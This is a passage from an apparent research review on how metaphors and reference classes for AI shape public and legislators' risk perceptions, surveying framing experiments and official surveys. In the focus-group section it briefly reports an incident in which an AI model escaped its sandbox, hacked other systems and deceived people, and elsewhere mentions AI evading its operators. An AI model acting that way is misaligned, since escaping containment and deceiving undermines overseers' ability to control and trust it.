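Representativeness affects which class people choose. A chatbot that answers in courteous paragraphs resembles a good office assistant, and office assistants rarely cause disasters. Reichenbach's rule was to pick the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but people who use this shortcut pick the class that looks most similar, whether or not it has any statistics. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel, whom the Institute for Law & AI quotes, argued that the two shortcuts together lead people to see a new technology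 through existing categories, and that a bias towards the status quo makes them more comfortable with existing law. If so, officials would tend to under-react to anything new, whatever its risks.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate numerically how risky things seemed to them, an approach the researchers called psychometric. Their 1979 article *Rating the Risks* compared ratings of thirty activities and technologies by members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and professional club, and experts in risk assessment. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

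The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty. The club members put it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the other groups did. But the experts rated ordinary electric power as riskier than the public did. The experts' ratings followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. The public's ratings followed those estimates only moderately.

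To find out what else people were responding to, the researchers had them rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether they can control it. People rated nuclear power's risks at or near the extreme for being involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They judged both electric power and X-rays to be more voluntary and familiar than nuclear power, and less dreaded, less catastrophic and less likely to kill if something went wrong. Since X-rays also involve radiation, radiation alone can't explain the fear of nuclear power. For the League members and students, the researchers could predict the risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings.

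Many of the qualities were correlated, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two factors, which Slovic later called *dread risk* (lack of control, catastrophe, death) and *unknown risk* (new, unobservable, delayed). Calling AI "the new electricity" invites a listener to apply to AI her feelings about electricity, which is low on both factors. She uses electricity every day and can switch it off at the wall. Her sense of AI's risk may therefore fall before the speaker has made any argument. A comparison with nuclear weapons would raise her sense of the risk just as quickly.

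That last step is an inference, though a reasonable one. Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly about nuclear power and electricity, but did not test whether the feeling carries over to something else that is compared to them. The ratings are also only correlated, so people may dread something because they already believe it is deadly.

The public's ratings were not mere error either. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. Those figures look far too high beside the official Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. But a person who counts only annual deaths, as the experts did, cannot account for a hazard whose worst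 year has not come yet, and the argument about frontier models is largely about such a year.

### Choosing what counts

Emphasis framing is the least dramatic of the four because it requires neither a false belief nor a strong feeling. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* (2023) gives the example of calling the COVID-19 pandemic a war, which stresses urgency and common effort but leaves out the search for the source of the virus and the period of recovery.

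A change of emphasis can also change who seems responsible. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) give an example in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*. People used to hearing about economic storms may assume that governments can only wait for them to pass, while people used to hearing about a "debt virus" may expect the government to find a cure.

The clearest case in AI is training data, for which the Institute for Law & AI lists several metaphors. If data is oil, it is a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and the danger is that a rival country gets more. This leaves out how the data came to exist and whether anyone misused it. If data is sunlight, everyone should share it, which ignores privacy. If data is labour, the people who produced it have a claim to be paid. A minister who heard all three metaphors would list different dangers after each.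 Even if her estimate of each risk stayed the same, she might change her mind about which one deserves a law.

### Beasts and viruses

All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a comparison changes people's minds. Framing has a reputation for large effects, partly because of an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They described a disease that threatened 600 people. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as meaning that 400 would die, only 22% chose it. But the two descriptions are logically equivalent, and neither compares the disease with anything else. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiment on crime, which people often cite as proof that metaphors steer policy, is a better guide to the size of the effect.

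Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. People wanted to trace the virus to its source and prevent its spread, and to catch the beast and cage or kill it. The researchers then gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a beast "preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods, and half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were identical. Enforcement, such as more police and more jails, was proposed by 74% of those who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as better schools and less poverty. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

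In a second experiment, online, the two versions differed by a single word, and 71% of the beast group proposed enforcement, against 54% of the virus group. Some people had asked for more police without saying what the police should do. When the researchers sorted these answers with a follow-up question, the gap widened to 59% against 37%. The gap persisted when people only had to choose which part of the city's affairs to investigate first, with 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group choosing the police or the prisons. A comparison that changes what an official looks up could have effects long after she has forgotten it.

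In a further experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word. The two groups proposed enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%), although thinking about the word beforehand should have been enough to produce a difference if "beast" only brought hunting and cages to mind. In another experiment, the metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence of the report, even though it was then freshest in memory. Both results count against simple association and fit structure mapping better, since readers seem to need the comparison early enough to organise the facts that follow. For instance, the report's mention of weakened "defense systems" means something different in a city with a virus than in one with a beast.

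The gaps of 18 to 22 points were more than twice the 8-point gap between political parties in the same data. Republicans seemed less responsive to the metaphors than Democrats and independents. A 2013 follow-up by the same pair, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

### A failed replication and a reply

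Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, identified three gaps in this design. The original experiments had no neutral version, so it was unclear whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced participants. The researchers hadn't asked participants for their views beforehand. And the "one-word" text contained other phrases, such as "in good shape" and "regain its strength", that could have reinforced the metaphor. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem" and a version without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked participants about policy before they read the text.

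They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three, one in Dutch and two in English, had about 250 people each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. The last had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (preferring two reforms) to 2 (preferring two enforcement measures), the average in that experiment was 1.05 for people who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for simply a problem. Reading about crime did make people favour enforcement more in the American experiment that also asked for their preferences beforehand, where the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 whichever version they read. A hearing on AI disasters might similarly make its audience favour strict rules, whatever comparisons the witnesses use.

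Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the fault lay in how one of the five policy options was classified. Earlier analyses had all counted "neighborhood watch programs" with more community outreach as enforcement. People rated that option 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement) in 2011, but a new sample rated it 37 in 2014. When they counted it as reform and combined the relevant part of the large Steen experiment with a new experiment of their own, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group preferred enforcement. They also objected to using "problem" as a neutral word, because people rated it as a much milder description of crime than either metaphor.

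The effect remains under the new coding, but it is smaller. Under the old coding, the same combined data had pointed slightly the other way, so the direction of the result depended on how one option was classified, and the 2011 rating of that option had come from only 35 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another test with two clear options, police patrols or school reform. Among 521 people, 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group chose patrols. They reported this as statistically significant (p = 0.039), but they had tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points, slightly more than the 7.6-point gap. They summarized the metaphor's effect as a shift of 5 to 7 points, compared with a difference of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and everyone else. In 2011 they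 had found the opposite, that the metaphor mattered more than party.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) reports a successful replication. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) found no overall effect, but some effect among right-wing participants. American Republicans had seemed harder to sway in 2011, so I put little trust in either finding about who is susceptible.

 

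### Ninety-one experiments

Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 experiments on political metaphor from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, which gives a better basis for an estimate than one disputed experiment. They required each experiment to have a non-metaphorical version for comparison, so they excluded the 2011 crime study but included all four experiments by Steen and colleagues. They measured effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (typical spread) of individual answers. The right-hand column below shows each effect as the number of people in a hundred who would change sides on a question that otherwise split everyone evenly.

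| What Brugman and colleagues pooled | Cohen's *d* | People moved per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 91 experiments | 0.11 | about 4 |
| Metaphor in the wording only | 0.04 | 1 or 2 |
| Metaphor in the whole concept | 0.22 | about 9 |
| Effects on beliefs | 0.29 | about 11 |
| Effects on attitudes | 0.10 | about 4 |
| Effects on intentions | not distinguishable from zero | none shown |

A metaphor "in the wording" consists of particular words, such as war terms in an article about the euro crisis. A metaphor "in the concept" organises the whole message, as when a journalist covers an election as a contest of strategy, even if the article uses no military vocabulary. This distinction suggests that a passing remark that AI is the new electricity should have very little effect, and that a speech treating AI throughout as an arms control problem should have more. For topics in science and education,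 however, which arguably include AI, the effect of metaphors in the concept was only 0.11, half the general figure.

The result for beliefs matters most for risk because that category included people's perception of threats. It comes from 23 experiments and has a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.46, or roughly 5 to 18 people in a hundred. The true figures may all be somewhat lower, because smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, and the average was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 in dissertations and other less selective sources. The difference between sources could be chance (p = 0.07), but it is what one would expect if journals were more likely to publish striking results.

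A single comparison should therefore change the judgments of a few people in a hundred, or perhaps ten if it shapes the whole message and concerns what is true rather than what to do. This effect is tiny compared with the thousandfold range that Freitas-Groff calculated by changing the reference class. People who hear a comparison evidently don't replace their old estimate with a newly computed one.

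Repetition could make the effect larger than these experiments suggest, since most of them tested one short text, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that they did not design theirs to maximize it. Familiarity with the subject reduces the effect. Steen and colleagues suspected that their readers understood crime too well to need a metaphor for it, and the German replication cites work by Göhring and Christmann in which metaphors about current politics swayed only people who knew little about the issue. Most people know much less about frontier models than about crime, so comparisons may influence their judgments of AI more, but only experiments that use comparisons for AI can settle this.

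## Do comparisons change what the public thinks of AI?

Reading about AI can change people's opinions of it in a single sitting, but most of the change seems to come from the text's claims and very little from its wording. It is less clear whether a comparison alone can change opinions, because most of the experiments didn't test that.

Researchers have varied three things that are easy to confuse. Some varied the *wording* of the same facts, so that one group might read that a model "makes decisions" and another that it "produces outputs". Some varied the *content*, giving only one group a warning or a statistic. A few varied the *class*, for example by telling one group that AI is a tool and another that it is a companion. People call all three "framing", which can mislead a policymaker. If she hears that framing changes support for AI regulation, she may decide to choose her metaphors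 more carefully, when the experiment actually gave one group alarming figures and another reassuring ones.

### Changing the words

The most careful test of wording concerns anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human abilities or traits. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, took excerpts from three articles about language models and three about recommender systems and edited each set into a humanlike version and a plain one. For example, the humanlike version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

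Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly gave each person a packet of seven or eight pages. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people may lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. After the researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, 718 remained in four of the groups. Another 97 had read a fifth packet, made up of warnings.

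Hou and colleagues subtracted the average change of opinion among people who read the plain version from the average change among those who read the humanlike one. They assessed the difference with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and so can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the data favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. The data favored no effect on ten outcomes for recommender systems alone and on seven for language models alone. Most of the remaining results for language models were inconclusive, including the one on losing control.

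The experiment could still have missed a small effect. An experiment with about 360 people per group has a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but Brugman and colleagues' pooled estimate for metaphors that appear only in the wording was 0.04. Detecting that reliably would take nearly 10,000 people per group. The result is therefore consistent with the older research on political metaphor. It also matches two earlier experiments on AI products, cited by Hou and colleagues, that found no overall effect of humanlike or trust-related language.

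A smaller experiment seems to point the other way. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a University of South Carolina study in which 122 students read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people in the story then went to the hospital, and one died. One version presented Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error" and acted on "what it knew" about its users. The other presented it as an instrument and made the company that built it the subject of the main sentences. The students then rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were on a scale up to 100.

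The chatbot's average blame rating was 49.9 when it was described as an agent and 49.1 as an instrument. The company's average was higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3), although the researchers had predicted that it would be lower. Because many students had answered exactly 0, 50 or 100, the researchers gave these averages little weight and used a statistical model that depends only on the order of the ratings. In that model, the agent version raised the chatbot's share of blame among students with little experience of AI (p = 0.032) and lowered the company's share, mostly among students with more experience.

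The researchers concluded that experience "inoculates" people against such language, because someone who already understands a system doesn't need the text to picture it. They cite two studies on robots. Factory workers found a robot more humanlike when its description called it Paul and said it waited patiently through the lunch break, but technology students did not. That would fit the finding that metaphors influence people most on subjects they know little about. But in the result for the company, the more experienced students responded more to the wording. Hou and colleagues, with about six times as many participants, also asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility, and humanlike wording did not change the rankings. The "Dr. A.I." effect is probably either very small or due to chance.

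Policy writers tend to be more confident than this evidence allows. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that anthropomorphic language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. Accuracy is another reason to avoid such language, even if it doesn't change how anyone judges the risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends "error" over "hallucination" partly because this "aligns our words with reality".

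### Changing the claims

The fifth packet in Hou and colleagues' study, labeled "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, including a suggestion that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading it, the 97 participants were less positive about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Participants also had less faith in safety testing, for which the corresponding ratio was about 37.

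That doesn't show that comparing AI to nuclear weapons changes people's opinions. The comparison was one sentence in a packet full of warnings, and the researchers didn't test the packet without it. They also compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The questions on safety testing were different before and after, and every participant got them in the same order, so the second set may have prompted more negative answers. More surprisingly, the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophe. Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI, but they weren't clearly more convinced of the danger that a nuclear comparison is supposed to bring to mind.

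An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), varied the claims people read about AI rather than the comparisons. It tested a "social progress" frame and a "Pandora's box" frame, neither of which mentioned Pandora to participants, in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 Americans in March 2020. The first frame was a sentence reporting that some people think AI can make people safer and solve many problems. The second reported that some people think AI is dangerous and "could spell the end of humanity". Participants read one sentence, both or neither.

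The researchers then asked about support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the alarming one about the end of humanity and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the two sentences was statistically significant, so the alarming sentence did not measurably reduce support compared with no sentence. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations, equivalent to moving about seven people in a hundred on an evenly split question. However, everyone had first read a definition of AI as computers with "thought processes similar to humans", so even the group that saw neither sentence had read a kind of comparison.

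More detailed claims had larger effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The positive group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more if governments also adopted other measures. The negative group read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message came in two versions, one citing a scientist and one citing the news.

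People who read no message rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive message raised that rating by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by 29. Opinions on policy moved much less. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies stood at about 42 on the same kind of scale, and the negative message raised it by 5.4 points. The positive message lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper's abstract lists it as an effect. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made little difference. Brugman and colleagues found a similar pattern for political metaphors, which affected people's beliefs more than their attitudes.

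The negative message was only about electricity, but it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive message, which was about heating and cooling buildings, increased people's interest in paying for a chatbot by 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies under the single label "AI". If so, good or bad experiences with autocorrect and shopping recommendations may affect how people judge frontier models, even if nobody explicitly compares them. The evidence is mixed, though, because the positive message didn't make people expect to use chatbots more.

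### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from harms that AI already causes, as critics often say. The study varied what people read about AI's risks in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research program of Zurich's universities. Stories of catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people continued to rank higher.

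Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the result as a reason to be skeptical of claims that one worry about AI displaces another. However, the experiments measured worry, and a legislature's time is more limited than a citizen's capacity to worry. A committee hearing on extinction takes time that the committee could have spent on biased hiring software.

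Worry doesn't always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may believe a warning about extinction but not feel that it is up to them to act on it.

An actual event seems to make such warnings more convincing. Engagious, a message-testing company, ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated a script moment by moment as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, details had come out of the Hugging Face incident, in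 which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. The company replaced the three executives with that story and reports that the future dangers stopped seeming implausible.

Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts and changed other parts of the script as well, so the size of the effect is unknown. The change is still suggestive, because listeners in July had to judge catastrophe by what a few rich men had predicted, while those in August could judge it by something an AI system had already done and so no longer needed an outside comparison. In the first round, people supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a low risk estimate doesn't always mean opposition to rules.

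### Changing what kind of thing AI is

Two experiments with short videos seem to be the closest anyone has come to varying the reference class itself. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*) based the videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behavior, by physical mechanism, by purpose and by intention. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos differed in one section and shared the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data.

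In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. They then asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated the models higher on thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but not on bodily capacities. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so viewers had inferred more than they were told. Gentner's account of analogy would predict such inferences.

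The machine and tool videos didn't change people's beliefs about the mental capacities of language models, probably because most people already thought of the models in roughly those terms. But the videos did change how people felt about the models. People who watched the tool video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who watched nothing (5.39 against 4.70), and they trusted its answers more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48).

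Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and found the same effect on the mental capacities people attributed to AI. This time participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, such as one that described the sunken city of Port Royal as a place where people can dive and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with these answers. So the class a person puts AI in can affect how she uses it, at least for about 15 minutes.

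Chen and colleagues didn't ask whether language models are dangerous, so these results don't measure perceived risk. People who credit a model with intentions might fear it more, because those intentions could be bad, or less, because the video presented the model as a companion. The videos also differed in content, not only in how they classified the model. The companion video had to discuss companionship, and the machine video explained how text generation works, which may be why its viewers noticed contradictions.

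Bingaman and colleagues also varied the reference class, more crudely, with pictures. Alongside the sentences, some participants saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, some saw two real household robots, some saw killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and some saw no picture. By themselves, the pictures had no significant effect on support, although the film villains should have reduced it and the smart speaker should have increased it if people judge AI by whichever example comes to mind.

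Pictures did matter in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the alarming sentence and the film villains. These are the extremes of sixteen combinations, so the half-point gap probably overstates the effect. An example seems to change opinions only when a claim accompanies it. Still, the survey dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when many people had little experience of AI to compare with a picture of a smart speaker.

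The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) has the most direct evidence that reclassifying AI can calm people. The institute, an American nonprofit that designs and tests messages for advocates, wanted the public to pay more attention to bias in AI systems. It recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, reading this explanation seemed to reassure some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over."

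But these were conversations with no comparison group, and the focus groups had 36 participants in all. The definition also doesn't justify reassurance, because an AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to evade its operators, only to act in certain ways. The definition seems to persuade people about this risk even though it isn't informative about it. FrameWorks names a different drawback, that hearing AI described as data processing may lead people to think of it as objective and free of error.

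FrameWorks wants to calm fears of an AI takeover partly so that people can concentrate on problems they can influence. Hoes and Gilardi found that worry about catastrophe didn't reduce worry about present harms, which weakens this argument. Advocates who want the public to care about bias may not need to calm fears of a takeover.

The FrameWorks Institute tested its metaphors more rigorously. According to its methods supplement, it first tried seven in interviews, including steroids, a telescope, a credit score, a rigged game and a high-precision saw. It then ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, comparing people who read a short message with people who read none. A message about AI as an amplifier of society's biases lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%. It also raised agreement that biased AI does harm by 3.6%, though this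 result was only marginally significant.

The FrameWorks Institute tested the "echo" metaphor in two messages. When the message was that AI echoes society's biases, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. When the message was that AI echoes the interests of people in power, agreement rose by 6.5%. Both messages used the same metaphor, so the claim about power probably explains the larger increase. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to use "echo" and "amplify", but its results suggest that the claims they attach to these verbs will matter more.

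Because the comparison group read nothing, these experiments varied the wording, the content and in some cases the reference class at the same time. Participants answered questions about bias, regulation and misconceptions such as the idea that AI needs no human input, but not about how likely a disaster is.

### The comparisons people already have

People have their own comparisons for AI before they take part in these experiments. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a synthesizer (for example, a chef combining ingredients).

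They also scored how humanlike each answer made AI seem. A language model estimated the probability that "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI", and the probability that "it" would. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is much more natural than "it is a teacher". A similar method rated how warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the period, the humanlike score rose by 34% and warmth by 41%.

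The scores and metaphors together accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people in how much they trusted AI, and for slightly less of the differences in willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. But nobody assigned the metaphors, so the influence could easily run the other way. Someone who has lost illustration work to an image generator may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. Still, the findings help explain why brief exposure to someone else's comparison does so little. A person who has thought of AI as a tool for two years already has an opinion and some experience to go with it.

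Cheng and colleagues also found that women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms, so the same comparison might be familiar to one audience and strange to another. Events can bring out comparisons that people already have in mind. When Engagious' focus groups heard about the model that had escaped its sandbox, they began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Participants had already heard a scripted acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which will have prompted some of this, but nobody had told them which films to think of or that the films were a fair guide.

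### The missing experiment

The obvious test of the effect of reference classes would tell randomly chosen people that AI is like electricity, autocorrect or nuclear weapons, hold everything else constant, and ask how likely they think a catastrophe is. A short search found no published test like this, though one may exist. The table lists the randomized experiments above by what they varied and what they measured.

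| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Wording (content in the "Doomsday" packet) | Blame, loss of control, jobs, safety testing, effect on society |
| *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* | Wording | Blame |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Content | Beliefs about AI's effects, support for regulation and subsidies |
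| Bingaman and colleagues | Content (sentences) and class (pictures) | Support for developing, funding or banning AI |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Content | Concern about catastrophe and about present harms |
| Chen and colleagues | Class, with some content | Mental capacities, trust, reliance |
| FrameWorks Institute | Wording, content and class together | Views on bias, misconceptions, policy |

Some experiments varied the reference class and others measured perceived risk while varying something else, but none did both. Researchers could measure both, because survey respondents are willing to put a number on risk. In a survey published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, Americans who had not been assigned a comparison put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45% on average, close to the 49% they gave for weapons of mass destruction. They rated AI's likely impact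 second lowest of 15 global risks.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive compared with the ones above. If a comparison moves people by 0.29 standard deviations, the average effect Brugman and colleagues found for beliefs, about 190 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. If the effect is 0.11, their average for all outcomes, the experiment would need about 1,300 people per group, or a little over 5,000 for three comparison groups and one group that hears no comparison. Hoes and Gilardi recruited twice that many.

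Researchers could start to answer this question with existing data. Hou and colleagues gave some people a packet about recommender systems and others a packet about language models, and asked both groups the same questions about losing control of AI. They wanted to find out whether humanlike wording matters more for one technology than the other, but the responses they published could also show whether people who have just read about film and shopping recommendations worry less about AI than people who have just read about language models. The packets differ in content as well as class, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the class. It would still come closer than anything yet to measuring how Senator Cruz's reminder about shopping recommendations and corrected text messages affects the people who hear it.

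## Do lawmakers respond to comparisons as the public does?

Lawmakers probably respond to comparisons as the public does, but hardly anyone has tested this for comparisons involving AI. Lawmakers have staff who read for them, party leaders and voters to please, and lobbyists trying to persuade them. Any of these could make lawmakers more or less responsive to a comparison than the volunteers in the public experiments. So far, researchers know more about what catches lawmakers' attention than about what changes how dangerous they think something is.

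### Seven thousand emails

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the largest experiment on lawmakers and AI. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices to invite them to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral information and a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each version stressed either technological competition or ethics.

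Emails with stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat this difference as a tie. The economic and ethical themes also did equally well, and they report that this held in both parties.

Engagement here meant clicking a link, signing up for the webinar or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if 50 offices in a thousand had responded to the control emails, about 67 would have responded to a story. A click doesn't show what the reader concluded. One legislator may have clicked on the story about Williams and come away worried about the police, while another clicked on the story about China and came away worried about falling behind. The experiment counts both the same way, so equal engagement can accompany very different judgments of risk. None of the emails the researchers describe grouped AI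 with another technology.

One result does fit the public experiments, in which metaphors seemed to sway people who knew little about a subject. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more. But offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, so having time to read the email probably mattered too.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

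Researchers have mostly studied officials' views of AI risk by asking them directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

In 2022, 37% of the officials expected AI to be good for the country between then and 2100, and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Most of the increase came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43% to 68%, while support among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%.

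Oddly, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the years in officials' views of particular effects, including surveillance, jobs, mental health, great power war and a dozen or so others. They may have missed modest shifts, because each official saw only some of the questions and the researchers corrected for the large number of tests. Officials may also have kept roughly the same list of harms but changed their minds about what sort of thing AI is. This is only a guess, because the survey didn't ask what they compared AI to.

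The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far larger than any effect researchers have produced by rewording a text about AI. However, the two surveys reached different officials, and events other than ChatGPT may have contributed to the rise that year. More than half of the officials also said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and comparisons ought to help most when people feel uninformed.

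An appendix to the same paper contains what may be the only randomized test of how framing affects officials' overall judgment of AI. Before the question about 2100, the researchers asked a random subset of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, but the plausible range was −0.03 to 0.27, so the prompt may have had no effect. The prompt encouraged officials to take the long view and didn't compare AI to anything, but the result gives no reason to think they are unusually easy to influence.

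### What 129 legislators thought was risky

State legislators have more say over AI than township officials do, but they are harder to survey. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey starting in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, or about 2%. Respondents from both parties mostly agreed about AI's risks in general. When asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

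They agreed less once the researchers named a specific use of AI. The table shows the percentage in each party who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Police use | 51% | 18% |
| Replacing human labor | 30% | 18% |
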